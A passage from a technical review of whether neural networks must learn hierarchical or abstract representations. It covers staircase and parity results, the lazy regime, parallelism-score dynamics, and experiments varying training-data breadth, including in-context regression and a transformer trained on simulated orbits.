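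The theorem requires the experimenter to know how many symbols belong to each group and to design the network to match. Expansions must be unambiguous, and each possible group must occur reasonably often. Most importantly, groups that are not synonyms must have detectably different class probabilities. Ren and colleagues show that randomly drawn rules usually satisfy this last condition, at least for certain combinations of size and depth when the first symbol of each group is evenly distributed.

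The training procedure forces the levels to form in order, whereas engineers usually train all the layers together. The proof therefore shows that each level gives enough information to build the next, but not that ordinary training builds them one after another or that this is the only way to learn the task. Ren and colleagues say their general conditions for layered learning are sufficient and explicitly do not claim that they are necessary. They also do not prove the other half of the original conjecture, that shallow networks need exponentially more data.

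*Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) proves a result for a different kind of hierarchy, in which each example has many labels. The simplest labels, such as "dark region" or "curved line", are easy to compute from the input. Each higher label, such as "leaf", is a simple function of lower ones, namely the sign of a polynomial of limited degree.

The proof uses a residual network, in which each layer adds a correction to the output of the layer below instead of replacing it. Daniely again trains it one layer at a time. The first layer learns the simplest labels. The next several layers make those predictions more definite, and the labels one level up are then simple enough to learn from them. The experimenter must know roughly how many levels there are and how complicated each step is, but not which labels belong to which level. The hierarchy can be much deeper than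 in earlier results of this kind, as deep as any efficient computation requires.

The main condition is that each training example comes with all its correct labels, at every level. Daniely notes that real datasets usually give only one, such as "dog" without "animal", and hopes that later work will cover this case. Without the intermediate labels, the top label may be impossible to learn in practice, as is probably true when it depends on a cryptographic function.

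Daniely suggests that people supply the missing levels. In a simplified model, the teacher's brain is a circuit of many small operations, and the teacher provides extra labels that are majority votes of randomly chosen neurons. Enough of these labels at each depth will almost certainly form a hierarchy that the network can learn. The proof requires more labels at each depth than there are neurons at that depth, so the teacher has to reveal a lot. Daniely proposes that the internet provides many such labels, because people have described the same things at many levels of detail.

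Breadth could matter because a wide range of tasks is more likely to include easy ones that help with learning the hard ones. But a thousand labels at the same high level would not help in this way, so the range of difficulty matters more than the number of tasks.

### Parities and staircases

The proofs above depend on the lower levels having some detectable relationship to the labels. Parity functions are the simplest functions that lack this relationship. A parity function multiplies together some of its inputs, each of which is +1 or −1. If even one of the factors is unknown, the product is as likely to be +1 as −1, so a network that has identified nine of ten relevant inputs can predict the label no better than one that has identified none.

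Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, trained a five-layer residual network to compute the product of ten of its thirty inputs, and it did no better than guessing. There are about 30 million ways to choose the ten inputs, and the gradient carries very little information about which choice is right.

They then trained the same network, with the same settings, on a sum of ten products:

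S(x) = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂…x₁₀

This function contains the product that the network had failed to learn, along with nine shorter ones. The network learned the whole function almost perfectly. Abbe and colleagues measured how strongly the network's output contained each product during training, and found that the products appeared in order from shortest to longest.

Each product gives the network a feature from which it can build the next. The network can easily detect x₁ because this input is directly correlated with the answer. It then needs to find only one more input to obtain x₁x₂. By the last step it has the product of nine inputs, and only 21 candidates remain for the tenth.

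In the network that Abbe and colleagues use for their proof, every unit squares a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a constant. A unit that receives x₁ and x₂ with equal weights can therefore compute

(x₁ + x₂)² − 2 = 2x₁x₂

because the square of +1 or −1 is always 1. A unit in the next layer can combine this product with x₃ in the same way. This is recursion in the literal sense.

The theorem covers any sum of products in which, for each product of two or more inputs, the sum also contains that product with one input removed. The weights of the products must not be too large or too small, and the training algorithm adjusts one unit at a time, layer by layer. Under these conditions, the training time and the number of examples needed grow only polynomially with the number of inputs and products. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that if the shorter products are missing, gradient descent on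 ordinary networks fails even where other algorithms succeed.

Gradient descent does not find the best solution here because a partial solution does not reduce the error. The product of ten inputs takes only nine multiplications, so an accurate solution would be small and could be built in layers. The data also contain enough information to find it, since solving a set of linear equations usually identifies the ten inputs from a few dozen examples.

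This failure does not apply to every possible neural network. Abbe and colleagues point out that one can design a network and its starting weights so that gradient descent imitates any efficient learning algorithm. But such designs assign different jobs to different parts of the network in advance, so they provide little evidence about what ordinary networks build on their own.

The two tasks differed only in their targets, but the network learned layered features on one and nothing useful on the other. The breadth of the inputs does not explain this difference, because both tasks drew them evenly from all of the roughly one billion strings of thirty values, the broadest possible set of such strings.

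Learning fails in a similar way on a version of the Random Hierarchy Model. Cagnetta and colleagues made every group of symbols equally common in every class, so that counting no longer reveals the synonyms. The data were still hierarchical, and the network's architecture matched the hierarchy, but in most cases its error stayed close to chance even after training on more than 90 percent of all possible inputs.

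Hierarchy can even make a task harder. A function is noise sensitive if randomly changing a few of its inputs makes the new output almost unrelated to the old one. If each input of a parity flips with a probability of 5 percent, the correlation between the old and new outputs is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, for ten inputs and about 0.00003 for a hundred. Li and Mossel (2025), in *Noise Sensitivity and Learning Lower Bounds for Hierarchical Functions*, prove that a function built by nesting nonlinear functions is noise sensitive if each nested function acts on its own separate set of independent inputs. This implies lower limits on how many examples neural networks need for agnostic learning of such functions, in which the learner has to find the best available approximation even if no function of the expected kind fits the data exactly.

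### The argument from computability

Poggio and Gabrieli (2026) make a much more general argument in *The Missing Foundations of Intelligence*. An efficient program performs a manageable number of simple steps, each of which combines only a few earlier results, so any efficiently computable function can be written as a layered network of small operations. They call this property sparse compositionality and conclude that deep networks with a matching structure are the right kind of model for such functions. They propose sparse compositionality as one of two principles behind both evolved and artificial intelligence.

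This is a good argument that layered solutions exist, but it does not support the necessity claim, because parities show that training does not have to find them. A product of ten inputs is efficiently computable and has a simple layered structure, yet Abbe and colleagues' network learned nothing about it. Cryptographic functions are also efficiently computable. The argument applies equally to functions that networks can and cannot learn, so it does not explain the difference.

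The small operations also need not be abstractions. One can compute x₁x₂x₃x₄ by multiplying x₁x₂ by x₃x₄, or x₁x₃ by x₂x₄, and neither pair of intermediate results describes the inputs better than the other. So a network may compute a function in layers that contain nothing we would recognise as a higher-level concept.

Poggio and Gabrieli recognise that the existence of a layered solution does not explain why gradient descent finds it. They offer their other principle, genericity, as a conjecture to explain this. Under this principle, the functions we care about keep the same general character when their inputs shift by a constant, and they contain simple components, such as linear terms, that are strong enough to guide training. They say genericity is less established than sparse compositionality.

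A short calculation shows why shifts matter. If every input of a parity increases by a constant c, the product of two inputs becomes

(x₁ + c)(x₂ + c) = x₁x₂ + c(x₁ + x₂) + c²

which now contains each input separately. The shift has added the lower steps of a staircase. With ten inputs and c = 0.5, however, the weight of each single input is only 0.5⁹, or about 0.002, compared with 1 for the full product. So an arbitrary shift may provide a signal that is too weak to be useful. Genericity therefore has to include a claim about how strong the simple components are in real tasks, and that is an empirical matter.

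### Networks whose features barely change

Even when the data provide a signal at every level, a network may not use it. In the lazy regime, a network fits its training data while its internal features barely change. This can happen when a network is very wide and its initial weights are large, because a tiny change to each weight is then enough to produce the right outputs. The network behaves like a kernel method, which combines a fixed set of features.

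When Cagnetta and colleagues trained deep networks in this regime on the Random Hierarchy Model, the number of examples needed grew exponentially with input length, as it had for shallow networks. Giving the network the right architecture did not help. Abbe and colleagues describe the known theoretical results for this regime as essentially non-hierarchical, and cite proofs that deep networks in it do no better than shallow ones.

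In the lazy regime, gradient descent can reduce the training error to zero without building layered features. But these networks do badly on new inputs from hierarchical data, which weakens them as a counterexample to the claim that layered features are necessary.

Learning features does not always improve performance, though. Petrini (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks*, studied shallow, fully connected networks, in which every unit receives every input. These networks can learn to ignore irrelevant directions in the input, such as a measurement unrelated to the answer, but they do badly when they have to ignore rotations or small smooth distortions of an image. They even become more sensitive to distortions during training, and a kernel method with fixed features may do better. Convolutional networks learn to ignore these distortions, and those that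 ignore them more tend to classify images more accurately. So the architecture, as well as the data, affects whether training makes a representation more abstract.

### A law for the final parallelism score

The models described so far treat abstraction mainly as grouping or combining features. Yang, Saxe and Latham instead worked out how the parallelism score changes during training. Their simplest model is a linear network with one hidden layer and two concepts, such as shape and colour.

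The average input for each of the four combinations of shape and colour contains a part that depends only on shape, a part that depends only on colour and a part that depends on how the two are combined. The third part lowers the parallelism score for shape, because it makes the difference between squares and circles depend on their colour. Yang and colleagues therefore treat it as noise and the shape part as signal, and define the noise-to-signal ratio as the strength of the first divided by the strength of the second. The training targets have a ratio of their own. If r is the square root of the product of the two ratios, the final parallelism score is

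(1 − r) / (1 + r)

For example, suppose the ratio is 0.25 for the inputs and 0.16 for the targets. Their product is 0.04, so r is 0.2 and the final score is 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67, which is between the inputs' score of 0.60 and the targets' score of about 0.72. With nine hidden layers instead of one, the extended version of the law gives about 0.71.

The model also explains why the score can peak during training and then fall back. While the parts of the hidden representation are small, each grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to the product of its strengths in the inputs and the targets. In the example, the noise grows at 4 percent of the signal's rate. If both start at the same very small strength, then by the time the signal has grown a thousandfold, the noise has grown by only about a third, and the parallelism score is about 0.997.

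Growth slows as each part becomes larger, so the noise increases relative to the signal. Eventually the strength of each part is proportional to the square root of its initial growth rate. The ratio of noise to signal in the hidden layer then approaches √0.04, or 0.2, and the score falls back to 0.67.

The smaller the initial weights, the higher the score rises and the longer it stays near 1. With very small initial weights, the score could start to fall so late that an experimenter stops training before then and concludes that the network has settled on a perfectly abstract representation. If the initial weights are very large, as in the lazy regime, the score never rises noticeably above its final value.

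The law is consistent with Wang and colleagues' proof that the best solution scores 1 when the targets are separate labels for each concept. Such targets have no noise, so r is 0. The law also covers noisy targets. When a language model learns to predict the next word, for example, the target is a sample from many possible words, and its noise-to-signal ratio may be substantial.

The exact solution makes the strong assumptions that the output weights are always at their best values for the current hidden layer and that the data are symmetrical in ways that keep the signal and the noise separate. In a nonlinear network that uses the error function, the final score stays close to that of the linear network. With ReLU, a common nonlinearity that replaces negative values with zero, the score depends more on the inputs and less on the targets. In the theory, noise-free targets then guarantee a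 score of 1 only if the inputs have at least as much signal as noise. If the inputs are almost all noise, the score approaches −1.

Yang and colleagues tested the main predictions in more realistic networks by training small residual networks on computer-generated pictures of objects, with size, orientation and background colour varied at random. As predicted, networks with smaller initial weights reached a higher peak score, deeper networks ended with higher scores, and the later layers of an eight-layer network scored higher than the earlier ones.

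The researchers also measured existing open models. In DINOv3, a vision model, the parallelism score for shape rose from layer to layer. The theory predicts that common nonlinearities weaken parallelism, so they removed the nonlinearity just before each layer they measured. The score rose or stayed the same in every layer. In Gemma 4, they tested 18 bilingual concepts, each consisting of 80 word pairs from two languages, such as English and Spanish. Removing the nonlinearity improved or preserved a classifier's transfer to new conditions for 17 of the concepts, but the average gain in accuracy was only about one percentage point. These measurements support the predictions about layers and nonlinearities, but they do not test the formula for the final score, because nobody varied the noise in the models' training data.

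The variety of the data does not appear in the formula, so broader data can change the final score only by changing the noise-to-signal ratios, which it could raise or lower. If new pictures averaged out accidental differences between red squares and blue squares, the input ratio in the example might fall from 0.25 to 0.04, and the final score would rise from 0.67 to 0.85. If the new pictures included materials that make shapes look different in different colours, the ratio might rise to 0.49, and the score would fall to 0.56.

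## Experiments that vary the breadth of training data

The theory leaves open whether broader data usually make a network's representations more abstract. To find out, researchers train copies of a network on narrower and broader data and compare the results. The effect of breadth is hard to isolate because broader datasets are usually also larger, and a network with more examples often trains for longer.

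### More levels of one game

The 2020 paper that proposed the diversity hypothesis tested it on CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges saws, enemies and lava to reach a coin at the end of each level. The researchers trained networks on fixed sets of 100 to 100,000 randomly generated levels, with two networks for each set size.

They extracted eight features from the third of five convolutional layers, each of which strongly affected the network's estimate of its chance of reaching the coin. Two researchers rated the features of every network. A feature counted as interpretable if it consistently picked out the same kind of object and affected the estimate in a sensible way. For example, a feature that responded to saws and lowered the estimate would count, but one that relied on background scenery would not.

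| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The middle column averages the two networks, and the last column averages all four ratings. Every network completed more than 99 percent of the levels it had trained on, so the training score didn't show which networks had interpretable features. A network trained on only 100 levels seems to have memorized how much time remained in each level, using irrelevant background objects as cues.

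The share of interpretable features was flat up to 1,000 levels, rose steeply, and levelled off at about 30,000. The tenfold increase from 1,000 to 10,000 levels added 54 percentage points, while the next tenfold increase added only 16. Performance on new levels started to improve earlier, rising from 63 to 74 percent while the features became no easier to interpret. Either these first gains came from something other than the features, or the ratings were too noisy to show an improvement in interpretability.

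The ratings were noisy. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5 percent of the features interpretable and the other rated 8.75 percent interpretable. The raters did not see how many levels each network had trained on, but they could sometimes guess, because networks trained on few levels produce unusually smooth estimates of their chances. They also stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear, which may have exaggerated it. They described the results as mainly illustrative and the hypothesis as "highly unproven".

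There is firmer evidence that the network used the features. Erasing the saw feature from the main network raised the share of levels it lost to saws from 0.37 to 12.76 percent, while other failures hardly changed. Making the saws invisible raised the share to 32.2 percent, so the network must also have had other ways to detect them.

CoinRun varies the layout of its objects and little else, and the researchers found interpretable features mainly in the layer that locates objects. Earlier layers seemed to have memorized small arrangements of coloured pixels, and later layers responded to mixtures of objects that the researchers could not interpret. This agrees with the diversity hypothesis, which treats each level of abstraction separately. But it gives no support to the claim that abstraction is recursive, because training on a hundred thousand game levels produced features for objects and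 no recognizable level of abstraction above them.

The researchers also tried to broaden the low-level data by generating new graphics for the objects and adding noise to the images. When they searched for the images that most strongly activated a feature, they still got only clouds of colour. They suspect that the network could still solve the game using visual shortcuts. If so, variety matters only when the task requires the network to handle it.

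The experiment does not separate breadth from quantity. All the levels come from the same generator, so a set of 100,000 levels is both more varied and larger than a set of 100. The well-known benefit of a larger training set could explain all the results in the table.

### More kinds of picture

Orientale Caputo and colleagues added new kinds of data instead of more samples of one kind. Their deep belief networks had ten hidden layers, narrowing from 500 units to 5. They trained the networks on shifted and rotated 2s, then on all the digits, and then added images of clothing, letters in three batches, and photographs from CIFAR-10. At each stage they measured how far the codes in layers five to nine were from the Hierarchical Feature Model, the distribution their theory predicts for a fully abstract code.

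As the training data broadened, the codes approached the predicted distribution and then moved away from it. The approach was smoother when the researchers added letters before clothing, presumably because letters are more like digits than clothing is. So two networks trained on the same final collection can differ because its parts were added in a different order.

The theory also keeps the average code length fixed, but in the belief networks the fitted value of g fell as the data broadened, which means the codes became longer and fine features more common. So although the networks' codes approached the theory's prediction, they were not quite trading fine detail for coarse distinctions as the theory describes.

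Only the first step, from altered 2s to all ten digits, kept the number of images fixed, at 60,000. The later steps increased it to nearly 295,000. Training time also grew, because each stage started from the previous stage's weights and ran for about 100,000 epochs, or passes through the data. A network that had finished training on the photographs had gone through seven stages and about 700,000 epochs.

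This could explain why one series collapsed when the researchers added photographs. They had split the digits in that series into five batches, so it ran for about ten stages and about a million epochs in total. When they separately increased the training time to a million epochs, the codes also collapsed, onto one or two patterns. A series that reached the same photographs in seven stages did not collapse. Orientale Caputo and colleagues attribute the collapse to limited capacity, but accumulated training seems at least as likely a cause. It is less likely to explain the hump, since they report the same general pattern with a tenth of the training.

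They avoided this problem by training the auto-encoders from scratch on each collection, and they averaged the results over six networks. The codes kept approaching the predicted distribution as the data got broader. After the researchers relabelled the units to get the best match, the ten most common codes in the networks with six hidden layers trained on letters and clothing were also the ten most probable in the theory. These networks never trained on photographs, so their data may not have reached the breadth at which the belief networks' codes began to move away from the predicted distribution.

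The auto-encoder results could still reflect the quantity of data as well as its breadth. The data grew from about 6,000 ordinary 2s to about 185,000 images, and since every network trained for ten epochs, those with more images also took more training steps. The results also depended on the design of the output layer. With a linear output layer instead of one that squeezes its values between 0 and 1, the networks tended to memorize individual images rather than detect features.

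### More questions about the same inputs

An experimenter can also broaden training data by adding tasks while keeping the inputs the same, which makes it easier to separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, did this with inputs that depended on five hidden variables. A first network scrambled the variables into a code with nearly 200 dimensions, in which only about 4 percent of the units were active for any input. A second network learned to answer yes-or-no questions from this code. Each question divided the space of hidden variables with a random flat boundary.

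After training, Johnston and Fusi fitted a simple classifier to the second network's activity on inputs from one half of the space and tested it on the other half. In a stricter test, they fitted a linear formula to predict the value of a hidden variable in one half and scored its predictions in the other half by r², which is 1 for perfect predictions.

With one question, the activity collapsed onto a single line, and with two it spread over a plane. Transfer improved as they added questions and levelled off once there were somewhat more questions than hidden variables. They then repeated the experiment with less convenient questions:

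| Version of the questions | Questions needed for 90% correct transfer | Questions needed for r² above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8 | 9 |
| One answer much more common than the other | 9 | 9 |
| Each question applies to only part of the space | 14 | 14 |
| Only one question answered per example | 11 | 14 |

The last row best separates breadth from quantity. In the standard version, every example comes with the answers to all the questions, so a network with ten questions gets ten times as many answers as a network with one. In the last row's version, each example has one answer however many questions there are. The network still learned abstract representations, though it needed a few more questions. This is good evidence that the variety of the questions matters, not just the number of answers per example.

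The levelling off fits a theorem by Vafidis and colleagues, in which once there are as many questions as hidden variables, more questions cannot add another variable. Johnston and Fusi show that, in a simplified version of their network, training mainly strengthens a part of the activity whose number of dimensions is about the number of questions or the number of hidden variables, whichever is smaller.

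The extra questions increased transfer to new conditions, but they made the same networks less abstract by another measure, invariance. The network trained on one question was close to perfectly invariant: it discarded nearly everything except the answer, and its activity fell into two separate clumps. The network trained on ten questions kept much more information about each input, and its activity along each answer was more continuous.

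More varied questions do not always help, either. Johnston and Fusi also divided the space into a grid of cells and randomly assigned "yes" or "no" to each cell. The answers to two such questions are almost unrelated, so a set of grid questions is in one sense more varied than a set of flat boundaries. But networks trained only on grid questions did not recover the hidden variables. When they mixed 15 flat boundaries with more than 45 grid questions, the networks' representations of the hidden variables remained strongly abstract. A broad set of tasks therefore seems to produce abstraction only if enough of the tasks share a structure, though many of the others can lack it.

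Vafidis and colleagues extended the experiment to networks that receive a series of noisy measurements. In their test with two hidden variables, they fitted a linear formula to three quarters of the space and tried it on the remaining quarter. The median r² across five example recurrent networks (which update an internal state with each measurement) was 0.96, compared with 0.97 when they fitted the formula to the whole space.

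Across different numbers of hidden variables, transfer was poor with fewer questions than variables and improved once there were at least as many, becoming almost perfect in transformers, the type of network used in most language models. In recurrent networks, the improvement was abrupt when there were few hidden variables and gradual when there were many. Whether transfer improves sharply at a threshold of breadth therefore depends on the architecture and the data as well as the number of tasks.

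Noise in the training data could partly replace breadth. Vafidis and colleagues found that recurrent networks trained on noisier measurements transferred better, even though the extra noise lowered their accuracy during training. With enough noise, networks trained on 3 questions transferred as well as networks trained on 12 questions with less noise. This fits their theorem, which also depends on noise. An experimenter who made the data both broader and noisier could easily attribute better transfer to the wrong change.

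These experiments provide little evidence about recursion, because the researchers chose the hidden variables in advance and built none of them out of others. The networks recovered a flat list of variables from a scrambled input, which is impressive but only one level of abstraction.

### Fewer ways to read a network

If broad data make a particular abstraction necessary, they should also rule out alternative ways of doing the task. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted these alternatives in networks small enough to search thoroughly. Each network received two binary inputs and learned one or more logic gates, such as AND or XOR (which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1).

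One of the networks, trained only on XOR, had 85 small parts that could each reproduce the gate's output without the rest of the network. On average, the units in each part could be described as logic gates in about 536 ways that were consistent with the units' activity. These descriptions often implied different algorithms, and the usual standards of interpretability research gave no reason to prefer one.

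The researchers varied breadth by training networks with two hidden layers of three units on one to six gates at once. As the number of gates rose to four, the number of valid descriptions fell significantly, though not to one. It did not change significantly beyond four gates. A second method, which started from possible algorithms and searched for them in the network, gave the same pattern.

The levelling off may be partly due to two binary inputs having only four combinations. Any gate's output can therefore be written as a weighted sum of a constant and the outputs of three suitably chosen gates. After the first few gates, learning more may place few new demands on the network, much as extra questions did in Johnston and Fusi's networks. Méloux and colleagues did not test this explanation.

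Apart from some added noise, the inputs were the same however many gates a network learned, so learning more gates did not require more varied inputs. But breadth might reduce the number of valid descriptions mainly by using up spare units. A network with three units per layer has less spare capacity when it computes four gates than when it computes one, and among networks that learned a single gate, the median number of valid descriptions rose from 38 with two units per layer to 910,000 with five. Fewer descriptions are also not necessarily more abstract, since a network's only valid description could contain no higher-level concept.

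### Memorized tasks and general methods

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest separation of breadth from quantity. It studies in-context learning, in which a network solves a task from examples in its input without changing its parameters. The researchers trained transformers on problems that each had a hidden list of eight weights. Each example consisted of eight numbers and their weighted sum, with some noise added. After up to 16 examples, the network had to predict the sum for a new set of numbers.

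A network can do this well in two ways. It can memorize the lists of weights used in training and work out which fit the examples best, or it can calculate the weights directly by ridge regression, a statistical method that works for any list. Memorization gives the lowest possible error on the training tasks, and ridge regression gives the lowest error on new ones. Ridge regression is also more abstract, because it keeps what all the tasks share and drops the particular lists.

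Raventós and colleagues varied the number of lists and trained every network on the same total of 128 million sequences. With up to about 64 lists, the networks performed like a predictor that had memorized the lists. With more lists, their performance smoothly approached that of ridge regression.

The researchers then kept the number of lists fixed and increased the number of sequences. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 lists, extra sequences moved the predictions away from ridge regression, so a network trained on too few tasks became more specialized as it got more data. Above the threshold, extra sequences moved the predictions towards ridge regression.

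Above the threshold, memorization would still have given a lower training error than ridge regression, but gradient descent missed that solution and found a more general one with slightly higher training error. The usual worry is the opposite, that an optimizer will miss the best solution when that solution is the abstract one.

Raventós and colleagues tested an obvious explanation, limited capacity, in several ways. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 lists, and making it deeper or wider raised the threshold. This supports the argument that a network with more room can memorize more cases before it needs a general method. But extra width did not change the threshold in the larger transformer. The networks also did better on new tasks than a blurred form of memorization would, even with the best possible amount of blurring, so they were doing more than remembering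 the lists imprecisely. Increasing weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, lowered the threshold but also made the predictions worse.

The threshold rose slowly as the tasks became more complicated, roughly doubling each time the number of weights doubled. It was about 16,000 lists for 8 weights, 33,000 for 16 and 66,000 for 32. The number of lists a network would have to memorize to be near every possible new one grows exponentially, so the network can learn the general method long before the training data cover the space of tasks.

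*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) measures breadth by the size of the region the tasks come from instead of the number of tasks. It treats each task, a list of weights, as a point on a sphere. The training tasks come from a cap around one pole, and the test tasks come from the opposite side. Transformers generalized there only if the edge of the cap was at least about 120 degrees from the pole, and this angle hardly changed with the number of weights. By this measure, a network needs very broad training before it learns a method that works everywhere, since a cap of that size covers three quarters of the sphere in three dimensions and more in higher dimensions.

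*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that the threshold in the number of tasks remains when the training tasks are more structured than an even spread in all directions, and that changing the test tasks does not move it.

The response was more gradual in other experiments. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) kept the total at 1.2 million training prompts and increased the number of tasks from 24 to 192, which reduced the prompts per task from 50,000 to 6,250. The gap between training-task and new-task error narrowed both for a learner that adapts its features and for a kernel learner, whose features are fixed. The feature-adapting learner improved mainly on new tasks, while the kernel learner improved on new tasks but got worse on training tasks.

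Better performance on new tasks after broader training does not by itself show that a learner's representations became more abstract, because the kernel learner also improved even though its features could not become more abstract. Raventós and colleagues mainly compared the networks' predictions, so they established that a more general method had appeared, but not how the network represents it. Their test is also difficult to repeat on ordinary text because, as they point out, it is unclear how to divide a text collection into tasks and count them.

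### How long the general method lasts

Breadth also affects the course of training. In Raventós and colleagues' smaller transformers, networks trained on few lists first moved towards ridge regression and then turned back towards memorization. The turning point came later when there were more lists, roughly in proportion to the square root of their number. Networks trained on more than 1,024 lists had still not turned back after 2 million steps, although this pattern predicted that they would have. The researchers took this as evidence that broad data change how a network learns, and that the result was not simply due to too little training.

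*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) describes a similar difference in a model simple enough to analyse mathematically. With few tasks, test error rises during training even as training error falls, whereas with many tasks both fall throughout. The paper gives a rough estimate of the boundary between these cases, placing it where test error is six times training error, so its exact location is partly a matter of convention.

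One possible reason for the change is that a network takes longer to memorize many tasks than a few, while a general method takes about the same time to form however many tasks there are. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) finds this pattern and attributes a first threshold to it, above which the general method forms before the network memorizes the tasks. A second threshold, with more tasks, probably comes from limited capacity, because the network can no longer store all the tasks and retrieve the right one. If so, a network between the two thresholds may learn the general method first and still have room to memorize the tasks later.

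*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) calculates this for artificial documents generated from a set of topics. The specialized solution's extra error is approximately the number of parameters that define the topics, divided by twice the number of words or other tokens in the training data. Doubling the number of topics therefore doubles the amount of text needed to specialize equally well. Above a certain number of topics, the general solution appears first and lasts longer as topics are added, but the specialized one eventually replaces it.

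Raventós and colleagues saw no such reversal above their threshold, though they acknowledge that their training runs were finite. If the topic model is more representative, broad data only delay specialization, and a researcher could find either solution in a network, depending on when training stopped.

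## Experiments where good performance came without the abstraction

Several of the failures described so far are not counterexamples to the claim that abstraction is necessary. The CoinRun networks that relied on background objects had trained on few levels, and the networks that failed on parities or worked in the lazy regime performed badly on new inputs. A counterexample needs data that vary in the respect the abstraction covers, and a test that would have detected the abstraction if it were present. It also matters whether the abstraction would have improved the score, because otherwise optimization would not have selected for it.

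### A network that predicts orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences (20 billion tokens) from simulated solar systems. Each system had one star and up to ten planets, with random masses and orbits. The network received the positions of all the bodies at regular intervals, either a week or six months apart, and learned to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that a planet stays where it is.

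There are two ways to predict orbits this well. Kepler described planets as moving on ellipses, which is enough to continue an orbit from its past positions. Newton explained the ellipses by a force between the star and the planet,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law is the more general abstraction because it also applies to falling apples and to planets that pull on each other.

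To find out which the network had learned, Vafa and colleagues tested its inductive bias, meaning the kind of solution a learner tends towards when its data allow several. Their test works as follows:

1. Define the state of a solar system as the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies, which together determine how it moves under Newton's laws.
2. Make 100 small datasets of 100 examples each, in which every label is a simple function of the state. The function differs between datasets.
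3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset, which means continuing its training on the new labels.
4. Give all the copies the same new inputs. If the network relies on the Newtonian state, inputs with similar states should receive similar predictions from each copy, and inputs with very different states should usually receive different ones.
5. Compare the results with those of an oracle, a simple model that receives the state directly.

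The network did poorly. It often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to predict gravitational forces directly. When they gave it 1 percent of the true forces in our own solar system, its predictions for the rest were poor. They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to summarize its predictions. They repeated the search on five samples of predictions, which they called galaxies:

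| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Galaxy 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas do not even include the distance. With the oracle's predictions, the same search found the true law every time.

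Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from one fine-tuned network, so the formulas are five attempts to describe a single function. The differences between them mainly show that none describes it well.

The comparison with the oracle is also uneven. The oracle received the planet's mass, which the transformer could hardly infer from positions because a light planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both bodies visibly move. The formula from that network was m₁/eʳ, which increases with one of the masses and decreases with distance but is still not Newton's law.

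They ran a smaller test on three commercial language models from mid-2025, whose training text presumably included many statements of Newton's law. For each of five solar systems, the models received a planet's whole path and the force at 10 of 450 points. Most of their predictions for the other points were poor. But the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, so the test also measured whether the models would recognise a familiar law without its name.

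### Whether fine-tuning erased the evidence

Fine-tuning changes a network, so a test that uses fine-tuning may destroy what the test is meant to detect. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that this happened in the orbital experiment. They repeated it with a transformer of the same size, but left the network unchanged and trained only a linear readout of the force from its internal activity. On 50 sets of systems outside the training range, the readout's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces, compared with 0.05 after full fine-tuning. A linear readout from the raw inputs reached only 0.45, so the network's processing had made the force easier to read.

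They also found that fine-tuning weakened information about speed and distance from the star in the deeper layers, while information about mass survived. They attribute this to narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass as the sun. If they are right, breadth itself had an effect, since further training on uniform data weakened an abstraction that had formed on varied data.

That explanation fits the test on our own solar system better than it fits the other tests. Vafa and colleagues say the systems behind their five formulas had stars of 0.5 to 5 solar masses, and their 100 small datasets also came from varied systems. Fine-tuning could still have damaged the network in those tests, but not because the star masses lacked variety.

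Internò and colleagues show that fine-tuning can also overstate what a network had already learned. They tested networks that had failed to predict a simulated supernova. The correlation between a linear readout and the explosion's internal energy was only about 0.2. After full fine-tuning it was 0.71, because the networks learned to predict the energy during the fine-tuning itself.

But a good linear readout does not prove that the network uses the force to predict orbits. Vafa and colleagues chose their method partly because a readout may recover several different descriptions of the state from the same activity without showing which one the network relies on. The formula that Internò and colleagues extracted from their readout was also approximate, with a 1/r² term plus a remainder that depended on distance and the star's mass. So it is still disputed whether the original network had no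 representation of the force, or had an approximate one with little effect on its behaviour.

### Ellipses instead of forces

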